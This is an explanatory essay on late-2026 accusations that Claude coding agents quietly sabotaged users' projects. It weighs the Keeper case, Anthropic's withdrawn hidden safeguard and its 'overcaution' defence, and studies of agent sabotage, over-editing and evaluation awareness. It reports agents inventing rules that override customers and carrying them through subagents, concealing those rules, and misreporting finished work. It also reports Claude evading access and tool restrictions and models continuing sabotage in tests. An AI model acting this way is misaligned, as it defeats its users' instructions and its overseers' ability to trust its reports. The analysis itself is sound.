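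Much less evidence is available for the accusation about the IQ model. Kozloski said that Claude had sabotaged it "intentionally", but he was still collecting the evidence when Faisal and Mark wrote about the case on 29 November. Until he publishes it, the charge rests on a report by a rival company's model, which he had asked to look for sabotage.

### Why Keeper's complaint differs from the research complaints

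Schirano and Astropulse said Claude did poor work on AI research, while Kozloski said it did competent work towards a goal Keeper had not chosen. A researcher who ends up with a bad image model has to infer a reason from the result, but in Keeper's case the agent had written a reason down.

The suspected motive is also different. Many accusers gave a commercial explanation for the research cases, since Anthropic might gain if Claude held back people who build competing models. That explanation does not fit Kozloski's complaint, because Anthropic does not run a dating service. Kozloski objected to the company's values, accusing it of "silently imposing your ideology on paying customers' products" and calling this "despicable hubris".

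The known limits on AI research don't explain Mark's account either. Anthropic put the trained-in limit on Fable 5.2, while Mark's account names Opus 5.5, and a rule about skin tone has nothing to do with designing language models. If Kozloski's records are accurate, the most natural explanation is that Claude picked up a tendency in training that led to this result without anyone at Anthropic intending it. Arbus's two best-known sentences leave open only this one of the accusation's three meanings.

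Many of the replies concerned Keeper's product, which sorts people by skin colour and estimates their IQ. One Bluesky user found it incredible that anyone would publicly complain that Claude would not help build an app for measuring skulls, 凤凰网 reports. The joke refers to nineteenth-century race science, whose followers measured skulls to rank peoples by intelligence.

The joke has a point about whether Claude should have built these features at all, but Kozloski's better argument is about how Claude avoided building them. Even someone who finds the features distasteful can object that, by Kozloski's account, Claude agreed to the request and left Keeper to discover the change a month later. If Claude had told the head of machine learning on 20 October that it would not use ethnicity or skin tone, the company could have argued, changed its plans or used another model.

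### Open refusals reported as sabotage

Some complaints that spread alongside these were about something else. The best-known person to make one was Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games. He replied to Astropulse's post, calling the behaviour "terrible" and saying that it had interrupted his research in set theory. According to Faisal, Sweeney later explained that he was criticising Anthropic's anti-distillation feature.

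That feature is meant to stop people from training a rival model on Claude's answers, and in June Anthropic had listed it among its visible safeguards. If Sweeney ran into something similar, a false alarm interrupted his research, and he had good reason to be annoyed, since he was doing mathematics and not training a rival model. But he knew that he had been interrupted, while Astropulse complained that a user would not know. Sweeney's post therefore does not support the claim that Claude secretly writes bad code.

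Sweeney told Arbus on 28 November that a company commits sabotage if it silently makes its model worse at tasks that compete with its own business. He thought open refusals were different, though still not good. As KIberblick remarked, Sweeney was judging what should count as sabotage and gave no new evidence.

A Reddit user took the commercial suspicion further and was "certain" that Anthropic had engineered Claude to refuse to make anything that could "compete with it". This is partly true, since Anthropic's terms forbid customers to develop competing models with Claude. But the user's claim is much broader, because almost any software company could compete with Anthropic in some way. Even if the claim were correct, it would be evidence of restrictive policies rather than sabotage, because a model that refuses a job has not pretended to do it.

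Faisal's summary of the wider complaints has the same mixture. Developers complained of scrambled data, of Claude running the wrong code, and of Claude refusing jobs that other models accept. Scrambled data might be a sign of sabotage or of an error, but a refusal is a sign of neither, so counting all of these together makes the case for sabotage look stronger than it is.

### The old system card that came back

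One piece of evidence seemed to come from Anthropic. Screenshots of a system card spread on X, showing a passage about safeguards, invisible to users, that made the model less effective at research on frontier language models. BeffJezos, a prominent X account, passed the claim on to a larger audience. Anyone who saw the passage beside Astropulse's post could easily have taken it as an admission of sabotage.

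The excerpt was genuine, although Faisal called it unverified. It came from the first version of Fable 5's card, and several writers had quoted it in June. But Anthropic had withdrawn the hidden safeguard on 10 June and replaced the passage a day later, more than five months before the screenshots spread. Arbus pointed out that the screenshots came from an outdated card, as KIberblick reported.

In the more recent system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic gave the opposite assurance, that its blocking safeguards "do not covertly change model responses". This doesn't prove that the company keeps its word, but it means nobody can use the old passage to describe the models on sale in November.

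Anthropic was partly responsible for the confusion. A screenshot doesn't show that a later version exists, and a reader who then checked the revised card would have found a description of visible safeguards but no explanation of the difference. Someone who already distrusted Anthropic might well have concluded that it had removed the evidence.

The screenshots do prove the narrower claim that Anthropic had built a way to weaken answers on a chosen subject without telling the user, and had been willing to use it on paying customers. The accusers were right to treat that as relevant.

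### The counter-reports

Other developers saw the same kinds of failure but interpreted them differently. According to KIberblick, some wrote on Hacker News that Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made equally clumsy decisions once a project went beyond well-documented problems. Research code often does this because it involves work for which few examples exist.

If two companies' agents fail in the same way, a secret policy at one of them becomes a less likely cause. But these reports, like the accusations, are recollections unsupported by matched trials in which both agents did the same tasks. Even if the reports are right about most failures, a few could have had another cause.

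Hacker News scores are weak evidence for the accusation. Zafar (2026) noted in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* that a thread about the sabotage reports had passed 1,100 points by 4 December, but readers upvote discussions they find interesting, and many commenters in this one disagreed with the accusation. The millions of views on X likewise show how widely the claim spread, not how many people had the same experience.

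### The argument that joins the cases

Each complaint has gaps, but together they make a more serious argument. In June Anthropic weakened Claude's help with AI research and hid each instance from the user. It still had a commercial reason to do so in November, because many of the people affected were potential competitors. Several users, working on different projects, said that Claude had quietly damaged their work. An accuser can reasonably say that Anthropic deserves less benefit of the doubt after being caught once.

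Many developers were ready to believe the accusations. 凤凰网 reported Drew Breunig's view that Anthropic had lost the trust of the people working at the edge of AI research. Without that trust, a denial from the company would persuade few of them, and even an ordinary failure could look suspicious.

The similarity between the reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reports were not independent. Astropulse looked for the problem after hearing the claim, and Kozloski asked Gemini Neon specifically to find sabotage three days after Schirano's post. Both men used the same rival model to inspect their code. If Gemini Neon tends to call poor code deliberate when someone suggests that it might be, two owners of quite different software would receive similar reports. People whose inspections found nothing also had little reason to post about it.

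Some pattern of failures would appear by chance even without sabotage. If 100,000 developers used Claude for machine learning, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a baffling and expensive failure in a given month, there would be about a hundred such failures every month. Most would normally attract no attention. After a post alleging sabotage had received millions of views, the affected developers would have a name for what had happened and a place to report it.

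Keeper's case is a better argument for the accusers than the number of complaints. If Kozloski's records are accurate, Claude can invent a restriction during a long job, carry it through several subagents and report the work as complete. It might do the same with a restriction about AI research. An agent that became wary of helping to build powerful models could decide to leave out some data or keep a slow method, and a later copy could describe the result as finished. This would explain how research projects suffered without an order from anyone at Anthropic or secret software on its servers.

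An explanation of this kind would leave traces. Kozloski could identify the hour when ethnicity became a protected trait because a subagent had written it down. Astropulse's session logs might contain a similar entry explaining why the high-resolution pictures had to stay out, or they might show that an agent ran short of memory and chose the easiest workaround. News reports on the research complaints describe neither kind of entry.

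## Anthropic's denial and its explanation

Anthropic answered the complaints through posts on X by one employee, Edwin Wee Arbus. KIberblick found no official company statement on 28 November, the day of Arbus's main post, and Schock (2026), in *Anthropic*, also noted that there was no press release. Arbus wrote "we" when he described what the company does, so readers could reasonably assume he was speaking for it. Deccan Chronicle and 凤凰网 were still relying on his posts a day later.

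Anthropic had already made part of this denial two weeks before Schirano complained. KIberblick points to the launch announcement of 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which states that the company does not alter the model's AI-research skills during use. If that statement was untrue, Anthropic misled its customers in writing.

### What Arbus said

Arbus first denied that Claude had been trained to sabotage work. He wrote that it "sometimes makes mistakes, and other agents might identify them". The remark about other agents fits Astropulse and Kozloski, who had both used Gemini Neon to inspect Claude's code. Arbus was right that a fault found by a rival model isn't proof of sabotage unless someone also shows why Claude made it. But he gave no evidence for his denial, and outsiders can't easily check it because they can't see the examples and rewards Anthropic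 used in training.

He repeated Anthropic's admission that the hidden limits in June were a mistake. Because of those limits, Anthropic can say that it doesn't secretly weaken Claude's answers now, but not that it never has.

Arbus also defended the limit that Anthropic trained into Fable 5.2. 凤凰网 reported him as saying that the limit affects what the model can do but does not secretly sabotage anyone's work.

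Arbus attributed problems in the developers' projects to overcaution, Claude's habit of following its own rules too rigidly. KIberblick reports that he applied this explanation to many of the complaints, but not all.

### How overcaution works

Suppose a developer asks Claude to improve a program that trains an image model. Early in the job, a test run crashes because the graphics chip runs out of memory. Claude gets the program running by making the batches smaller, then writes a rule in its notes that is sensible at the time: "Never use more than 8 pictures per batch."

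An hour later, Claude fixes a different fault that had been wasting most of the memory. Batches of 64 would now fit, but the rule is still in the notes. By this time the job's transcript is longer than the model can take in at once, so the record of the crash has dropped out. When Claude rereads its notes, it finds the rule but not the reason for it.

Claude then hands the training script to a subagent and copies the rule into the instructions. The subagent never saw the crash, and nothing in the instructions shows that the batch limit came from Claude and not the developer. Even if it notices that larger batches would be faster, it keeps to 8 as instructed, and the developer gets a slow program because of a limit they never asked for.

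The rule is more likely to survive this copying than the information about who wrote it, because an agent can easily copy a short command and leave out its history. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent has a four-in-five chance of keeping the remark "this was my own decision" each time it rewrites the notes. After five rewrites, the chance that the remark is still there is about one in three (0.8⁵).

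A subagent that can't tell who wrote a rule also has a good reason to obey it. If breaking a real instruction from the developer would be ten times as bad as following a pointless one, the subagent should obey whenever there is more than a one in eleven chance that the developer wrote the rule. A subagent that weighed the risks this way would follow many rules it thought were probably pointless, and the developer would end up with a slow program even though each decision was sensible.

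Longer tasks give more opportunities for this to happen. Anthropic reports that the new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A job of that length can involve many notes and handovers.

Claude's overcaution is harder for users to notice than the caution that Anthropic builds into its service. In the system card for Fable 5.1, published in September, Anthropic said that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution". Users learn that something has happened when a request is blocked, but they get no notice when Claude follows an unnecessary rule of its own. They find out only if Claude mentions the rule or someone reads the log.

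### How it could have produced the Keeper result

Much of Kozloski's timeline fits this explanation. Once a subagent had added its restriction on ethnicity to the plan, later subagents would have read it alongside Keeper's real requirements. The subagent that deleted members' skin-tone preferences called the deletion a correction. An agent would naturally choose that word if it took the restriction as the specification and saw the preferences as errors, but it would be a strange word for deliberate damage.

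Claude made the problem worse by treating the silence of Keeper's head of machine learning as consent. An agent reading the log afterwards could have seen a restriction that had apparently passed review without complaint, and this could happen without anyone at Keeper or Anthropic wanting it.

Overcaution explains why the rule lasted better than it explains where the rule came from. In the invented example, Claude limited the batches because of a crash. Nothing comparable happened at Keeper, whose staff had asked for the opposite of the rule. The rule most likely came from something Claude learned in training about discrimination. The first subagent replaced the customer's decision with its own, which goes beyond holding on to an old rule for too long.

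Overcaution also does not explain why Claude's draft of 19 November left out the restriction. An agent that took the restriction seriously would have had good reason to mention it. In KIberblick's and 凤凰网's accounts of the post, Arbus explains why Claude might follow a rule too rigidly, but not why it would fail to tell the user about it.

### The comparison with Opus 5.5

Arbus said that overcaution is not specific to machine learning, and that Anthropic also sees it in Opus 5.5, which did not go through the training changes made to Fable 5.2. If so, those changes can't be the only cause of the overcaution. Mark's report that Keeper was using Opus 5.5 is consistent with Arbus's account.

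The comparison doesn't show that the changes had no effect. Suppose Opus 5.5 kept following an unnecessary rule in 2 of every 100 long tasks and Fable 5.2 did so in 6. Arbus's statement would still be true, although the problem would be three times as common in the model with the limit. Anthropic would need to publish rates for both models on the same tasks to rule this out, and other differences between the models could still affect the result.

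The comparison is also bad news for customers. According to Arbus, anyone who gives Claude a long job could encounter the habit, including users of the cheaper model. If it came from the limit on AI research instead, people doing other work could ignore it.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the new model's system card and quoted a finding that may be related. Anthropic had given teams of biology experts up to 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2, and reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" like those of earlier models. Mythos 5.2 brought in loosely relevant scientific papers, overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and misjudged which technical details were important. A model that often misjudges the importance of details could plausibly treat a passing note as a firm requirement, although none of the reported failures is itself overcaution.

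### What the denial covers

People who say Claude sabotages work make three claims, and Arbus most directly denied the claim that Anthropic trained it to. The statement is about the purpose of the training, so it could be true even if the training unintentionally led to bad code. For example, Anthropic might have trained Claude to be wary of certain subjects, and that wariness might have made its code worse. But the statement would be false if Anthropic had rewarded Claude for spoiling research code.

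The company also denied interfering with answers about AI research while Claude is in use. The June episode is a reason to doubt this denial, but also a reason to believe it, because Anthropic disclosed that unpopular policy and would now have to be lying about a new hidden safeguard.

Arbus did not rule out the remaining claim, that the damage is a side effect of other training. Overcaution is a mild version of this, because a habit Anthropic did not want leads Claude to act against its users' wishes. Arbus objects to calling this sabotage. He is clearly right about the invented batch limit, since Claude was trying to keep the program running. Keeper's case is harder to dismiss, because the whole purpose of the rule in that case was to stop the software from doing what the customer had asked.

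Anthropic has documented other unintended conduct by Claude. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published seven weeks before Arbus's post, describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

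These cases are poor evidence that Claude damages its users' projects, because in several of them Claude evaded a restriction, whereas at Keeper it invented one. But they do show that a developer can truthfully say it did not train a model to do something the model does.

### Tests for dishonesty and sabotage

Anthropic tests its models for some of this behaviour before release. The broadest result is its rating of alignment risk, the danger that a model will cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" for Fable 5.1, because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The rating stayed at "low" for Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it. Because the rating covers only catastrophes, it does not rule out the kind of damage that developers reported, such as a ruined training run.

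Reports on coding work are more relevant to the dispute. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic found in June that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6 per cent of cases, compared with 65.2 per cent for an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6. If the 4.6 per cent rate applied in ordinary use, a developer who received 20 summaries a week would get about one dishonest summary a week on average. The models that developers were using in November may have done better or worse.

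For Mythos 5.2, *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites a different result from the system card. In 63 per cent of research tests, the model quit without running an experiment. Kowalski says this can look like sabotage. But a developer can easily notice that an experiment is missing if the agent admits that it stopped. Quitting would support the accusation only if Claude reported results from an experiment that it had never run.

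The UK government's AI Security Institute tested four earlier Claude models directly for sabotage. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, the institute gave the models AI safety research to do inside Claude Code and realistic opportunities to undermine it quietly. None of them started to sabotage the work unprompted. Researchers also gave the models tasks in which an agent appeared to have already begun the sabotage, to see whether they would continue it. Mythos Preview, one of the four, continued it in 7 per cent of cases.

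A result of zero can't rule out rare sabotage. If a tester sees none in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The institute also tested none of the models that developers were complaining about in November. Still, its results make a general tendency to sabotage research less likely. The 7 per cent result suggests that some Claude models will occasionally continue in a bad direction that they would not have chosen themselves. This may be relevant to Keeper, where later subagents inherited work that an earlier one had turned away from the customer's instructions.

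Such tests are less convincing if the model knows it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic measured this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal state during simulated conversations, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of the conversations, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5.

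Awareness of a test could have made the model more careful, less careful, or different in some harmless way, so the 43 per cent figure doesn't measure how often it behaved better than usual. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without one, nobody can say how well the results predict what Claude does for a paying customer.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it left out

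Arbus asked affected users to send their session IDs, which Claude Code displays when the user types "/status". Each ID identifies one job, so Anthropic could use it to look for the cause of a fault instead of guessing from a description on X. KIberblick advised developers with a specific suspicion to send the ID, saying this was the only way to find out whether overcaution, the training limit or an ordinary error was responsible.

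The arrangement requires accusers to trust the company they are accusing. Anthropic would choose which records to examine and what to say about them. Some of the people with the strongest suspicions were building their own AI models and might not want to draw Anthropic's attention to that work.

Arbus also suggested asking Claude to list the rules it had made for itself during a task, and then deleting the ones that weren't needed. This should help with rules that are still in the notes, but it may miss a rule that a subagent followed without recording it, or one that Claude now believes came from the user. A developer can reduce that risk by reading the notes and the subagents' instructions.

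In the accounts of his post, Arbus did not say how often overcaution occurs, identify a disputed project in which Anthropic had confirmed it, or promise a fix. KIberblick found no independent investigation that others could check. Overcaution therefore remained a plausible explanation that Anthropic had not demonstrated in any of the cases developers had complained about. With a customer's permission, Anthropic could publish the log of a disputed session and show where Claude wrote the rule.

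## The view that ordinary agent errors look like sabotage

Anthropic's own explanation is overcaution, and people who distrust the company have little reason to accept it. Drew Breunig published a different innocent explanation on 27 November, hours before Arbus's main post. He called Anthropic's hidden safeguard of June "a terrible decision", but considered the charge that Claude was silently sabotaging code "unsubstantiated". He suggested that users might be seeing proactivity, an agent's habit of making choices and changes that nobody asked for.

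### Why agents make unrequested changes

Instructions never cover every detail, so an agent that doesn't stop to ask questions has to fill the gaps itself. According to Breunig, it fills them based on what the user wrote, what it finds in the project's files, and what is common in its training data.

Following usual practice works well for ordinary jobs. A coding model was trained on many login pages, and someone who asks for one probably wants the usual kind. But experiments often depart from usual practice on purpose. A researcher may train a model on wrongly labelled pictures to see how much damage the labels do, and an agent that corrects the labels in an attempt to help ruins the experiment.

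Breunig thinks AI companies are badly placed to notice the problem. Their own engineers help decide what a model does by default, so short instructions work for them. Everyone else has to spell out whatever they want done differently.

The same readiness to act can be impressive. In June, Willison described how Claude Fable 5 needed measurements from a web page, so it wrote a small web server and had the page send the numbers there. Few users would object to an extra program that helped solve their problem, but an extra change in an experiment is objectionable because it affects the result.

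### Breunig's own experiments

Breunig had this trouble himself when he used Claude for new experiments with what he calls decision models. If he made an offhand remark or noted a question for later, Claude would change many variables in the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and repeat the run.

He attributed this partly to how strictly Claude follows instructions. If a researcher writes "I wonder whether the blurry pictures matter", an agent trained to obey may take it as a request to remove them, while a colleague would probably take it as something to consider later.

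In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) measured a similar habit in other companies' models. They cut 100 real coding sessions short and had an AI model continue each one as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 continuations, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of the changes affected only comments or documentation. Lim and Neo tested no Claude model, so their figures don't show how common the habit is in Claude.

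Breunig largely fixed his problem with a skill that told Claude to work scientifically by basing its hypotheses on observations, keeping other variables fixed and trying one thing at a time. This is some evidence against hidden degradation, because there is no obvious reason why a safeguard on Anthropic's servers would stop when a user added rules about method. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the model takes advantage of loose instructions, since stricter instructions would leave it less room to do so.

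Clear limits also helped in a more formal test. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (*Overeager Coding Agents*, 2026) gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to do. Claude Code went beyond the task in 17.1 per cent of scenarios without the statement and in none of the same scenarios with it.

Breunig had similar trouble with OpenAI's GPT models and with GLM, a Chinese family of models. He also had it with models whose guardrails had been removed, so the failure can happen without them. Claude's guardrails could still cause some of its failures, and outsiders can't remove them to check because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. Breunig describes all this from memory, without logs or counts, so his evidence has the same weakness as much of the accusers'.

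### How extra changes spoil an experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a higher learning rate would improve a model that sorts pictures into categories. In the first run, the script trains the model on 100,000 pictures in batches of 32, and the model sorts 80 per cent of the test pictures correctly. The researcher asks an agent to double the learning rate and run the script again, and mentions in passing that some of the pictures look blurry.

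The agent doubles the learning rate. It also removes 15,000 blurry pictures from the training data and raises the batch size to 64 because the graphics chip has memory to spare. The new model scores 77 per cent, and the agent reports that the run with the higher learning rate is complete.

The researcher would naturally conclude that the higher learning rate made the model worse by three points. But the agent changed three things. If their effects simply add up, the result shows only that

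learning rate + batch size + filtering = −3 points.

The higher learning rate might have gained two points while the larger batches lost four and the filtering lost one. It might equally have caused the whole three-point drop by itself, so the researcher can't tell whether to keep the higher rate.

The three changes probably also affect one another. The first script adjusted the model 3,125 times in each pass through the pictures (100,000 ÷ 32), and the second about 1,330 times (85,000 ÷ 64). A learning rate that is too high for 3,125 adjustments may be about right for 1,330. Separating the effects completely would take eight runs, one for each combination of old and new settings, and the researcher has done only two. One more run with the old pictures and batch size would answer the original question, but the researcher will do it only after noticing the extra changes.

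Researchers who work with agents know this danger. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, has the rule "One Variable per Experiment", because agents tend to combine a change that worked with their next idea. It also describes an agent that ran out of memory and concluded that the method it was testing "doesn't scale". The real cause was an unnecessary table of numbers. With the table removed, the method, which anyone who believed the agent would have abandoned, did much better than the baseline.

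An unfinished change can do as much harm. *Confining Nondeterminism* (2026) describes a scenario in which a researcher interrupts an agent after it has changed how the training script splits the data, but before it has changed the evaluation script to match. The evaluation script then tests the model on data it was trained on. Nothing crashes, and every later score is "quietly meaningless".

Someone who inspected the code in the learning-rate example would find a smaller data set and a different batch size that the researcher had not asked for. They could fairly call these "active decisions", the phrase Astropulse used for what the audit had found in his tools. The agent chose to make the changes, but it was not trying to spoil the experiment.

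### Agents that follow bad advice

An agent that acts on passing remarks will also act on mistaken ones. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this on tasks from six existing benchmarks, adding a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task. In a bug-fixing task, for example, the user might say that the bug was probably in one file when it was in another. The task and the correct answer stayed the same, so the agent could succeed by ignoring the suggestion.

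They measured the damage as the relative fall in the agent's score. An agent that solved 80 tasks out of 100 without the bad advice and 60 with it would have fallen by a quarter. The largest fall was on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped by nearly half, from 67.4 per cent to 36.0. Claude Opus 4.8 was generally the most resistant of the five models, but even its score fell from 90.0 per cent to 75.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software faults.

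The agents often saw that the advice was bad and didn't say so. In simulated customer-service conversations, they recognised the problem in their private reasoning in about 92 per cent of cases. But the three Gemini models did not tell the user in between 23 and 34 per cent of the cases where they recognised it. Wu and colleagues collected the passages in which agents went along with bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8 expressed doubt and complied anyway in 19 per cent of its passages, the highest share of the five models.

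A session log of such a run could look incriminating, because it would show that the agent knew the plan was bad, carried it out and kept quiet. But sabotage also requires that the agent aim to cause damage, and in these tests the agents were giving in to the user.

### Agents that edit too much

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do to code that is already good. The test set was 50 short, clean programs and 10 highly graded student projects. For each one, a simulated developer asked the agent ten times to refactor the code (tidy it without changing what it does), but never said what to tidy. Two Claude models and three GPT models each worked on all 60, for a total of 3,000 turns.

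Most of the improvement came in the first turn, but the agents made no changes to the code in only 454 turns. On the short programs, before they first stopped, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed about 8 times as many lines as the original program contained, and GPT-5.4 changed 31 times as many. Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose this unusually persistent user, so the figures don't represent typical use.

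Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to stop on the short programs, at about the third turn on average, but it then started again and changed more code after its first stop than any other model. On the student projects, it edited the code in 71.7 per cent of the turns in which it seemed to say that no change was needed. A keyword search identified these statements, so some may have been misclassified. In the rest, the agent told the user that no change was needed and edited the code anyway, when the only pressure on it was a request to keep tidying.

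Agents also make unnecessary changes in ordinary repairs. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) of Microsoft examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They removed each changed block of code in turn, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, about 11 per cent of the changed blocks in an average repair were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks they checked with further inputs, 89 per cent changed what the program did. Human developers' repairs contained slightly more unneeded code by the same measure, but less under a stricter check.

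Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, classified 530 working repairs in which five leading models had changed far more code than necessary. In 64 per cent of them, the model had added broad checks or fallbacks. These are often sensible in a website but can do harm in a training script. For example, a fallback that replaces an unreadable picture with a blank one keeps the script running, but the model being trained then learns from blank pictures.

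Ordinary scores may not reveal these errors. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents made unintended changes inside functions in up to 59 per cent of coding cases while appearing to complete their tasks.

### Agents in unfamiliar research code

Most of these tests used ordinary software, but *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on machine-learning research by asking them to reproduce one result from each of 100 recent papers. Where the researchers had released their code, data and trained model, the best agent succeeded on 41 per cent of the papers. The best rate fell to 27 per cent where the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15 per cent where it had to write the code from the paper's description.

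Most of the failed attempts ended with computing time unused. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. A developer whose agent did this could receive a complete-looking script and a bad model, much as Astropulse did.

The four agents used models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Meta, so Anthropic's policies cannot explain their failures. But Fable 5.2 is stronger than some of these models, so an accuser could reasonably expect it to make fewer such mistakes.

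*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two longer research projects. Reviewers read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had begun with attractive claims and dropped them when the results were negative. The reviews show that reading the logs can establish whether agents misled researchers in a particular project, though two projects are too few to show how often this happens.

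### Whether the harm is specific to Claude or to AI research

Breunig's view explains scattered errors well. If proactivity is the cause, agents from several companies should make unwanted changes wherever the work is unusual, and the research shows that they do. Proactivity alone would not explain a harm that only Claude causes, or that appears only in AI research, and many of the accusers say they suffered such a harm.

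Complaints would cluster around machine learning even if agents made mistakes equally often everywhere, because a fault in a training script is harder to spot than one in a website and can waste days of expensive computing.

Ordinary errors would also cluster around Claude if most of the people affected used it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions, and Claude models wrote about 95 per cent of the responses for which the model was recorded. Developers chose to share those sessions, so the figure isn't Claude's market share, but it shows that a group of developers can have almost only Claude failures to report.

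The accusers could answer that Claude's failures are worse than other agents'. General coding tests don't support this, as the following results show.

| Source | What it measured | Claude | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Relative fall in Terminal-Bench score after bad advice | Opus 4.8: 9.1% | GPT 5.5: 24.2%; Gemini models: 20.0–46.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Lines changed before first stop, as a multiple of the original short program | Two models: 8.2 and 9.4 | Three GPT models: 9.5–31.0 |
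| Goel and colleagues | Unneeded code in successful repairs on SWE-bench Verified | Opus 5.5: 10.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 11.1%; Gemini Flash models: 20.9–23.5% |

None of these studies tested Fable 5.2, and none looked at Claude's own machine-learning research. A model could do well on all three measures and still spoil AI research.

Even a clear gap between companies would not prove sabotage, because ordinary errors also differ by company. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a project's instruction file contradicted its working code. OpenAI's Codex rewrote the code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote the existing code. This difference does not show that OpenAI trained Codex to sabotage projects with outdated instructions.

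Astropulse came closest to showing a harm specific to Claude, because he compared it with a rival on the same kind of job, but he reported only one training run with each. The news accounts of his, Schirano's and Kozloski's complaints describe no repeated trials of different companies' models, and no equally unfamiliar task outside AI on which Claude did better. Without such a task for comparison, readers can't tell whether Claude had trouble with AI research in particular or with unfamiliar work in general.

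Keeper's case doesn't fit the narrower charge either, because the disputed rule concerned skin tone. Breunig had seen other reports of sabotage involving privacy, copyright and regulation, and he expected Claude to fall back on its training in such matters. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their sessions. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38 per cent of the episodes in which developers objected to its conduct, and in a small share of those its usual way of working had overridden what the developer wanted. It had misreported its own work in 23 per cent of all the episodes. Kozloski therefore complained of two known failures of coding agents, though a restriction that lasts for weeks and spreads through several subagents is much more serious than most.

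Breunig himself pointed out the best evidence of a gap specific to Claude and to AI research, which is that Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3 on benchmarks of AI development. Proactivity doesn't obviously explain why such a capable model would fall behind on this subject. One possible reason is the limit that Anthropic had trained into the model and announced two weeks before the complaints began.

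## Whether the disclosed limits on Fable 5.2 amount to sabotage

Anthropic disclosed the limit in its launch post of 9 November, in a passage that Breunig quotes. It said it had held back the skills that could "most directly accelerate AI development", such as optimising kernels for accelerators (AI chips) and improving the architecture of large language models. It wrote that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 "perform at about the level of Opus 5.5" in such areas.

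Anthropic said it had made sure the change did not affect agentic coding, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research, including interpretability, the study of how models work inside. It added, "We do not alter these capabilities as the model is being served". Read strictly, "these capabilities" are only the unaffected ones, so the statement would not rule out interfering with answers about kernels or architecture. Arbus later covered those topics too, denying that the company degrades answers about AI research during use.

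### The skills that Anthropic held back

A kernel is a program that tells a chip how to carry out an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Chips can often calculate faster than they can move numbers to and from memory, so writing a fast kernel depends largely on avoiding trips to memory. Suppose a multiplication and an addition take 1 millisecond each and every trip to memory takes 2. Two separate kernels would multiply, store the result, fetch it, add and store, which takes 8 milliseconds. A single kernel that does both calculations before storing the result takes 4.

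A language model's architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside it. In the usual design, the model compares every token with every other, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 10 billion comparisons. If the model compares each token with only the previous 1,000, it needs about 100 million. It is hard to find a design that saves this much work and still works well on long texts.

In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic rated the model's AI-research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, but far from enough to replace the company's own scientists and engineers. Mythos 5.1 was the previous version of the model now sold as Fable 5.2. By Anthropic's account, a customer who upgraded from Fable 5.1 lost nothing in the limited areas and may have gained a little. Without the limit, the same training would probably have brought a larger improvement.

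### Fallbacks and refusals

When a request falls within a small set of topics, Anthropic's service also passes it to Opus 5 and tells the user. The only example in the passage Breunig quotes is writing kernels for "certain nonstandard accelerators". Opus 5 is the predecessor of Opus 5.5, so on these topics a customer who pays for Anthropic's best model gets an answer from a model weaker than even the announced level.

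Developers who connect their own software to Claude may get a refusal instead, in the "frontier_llm" category. KIberblick identifies the field of the reply that contains the reason. Software that never reads this field could record the refusal as an ordinary failure, leaving its owner with a puzzling gap in the results even though Anthropic had given the reason.

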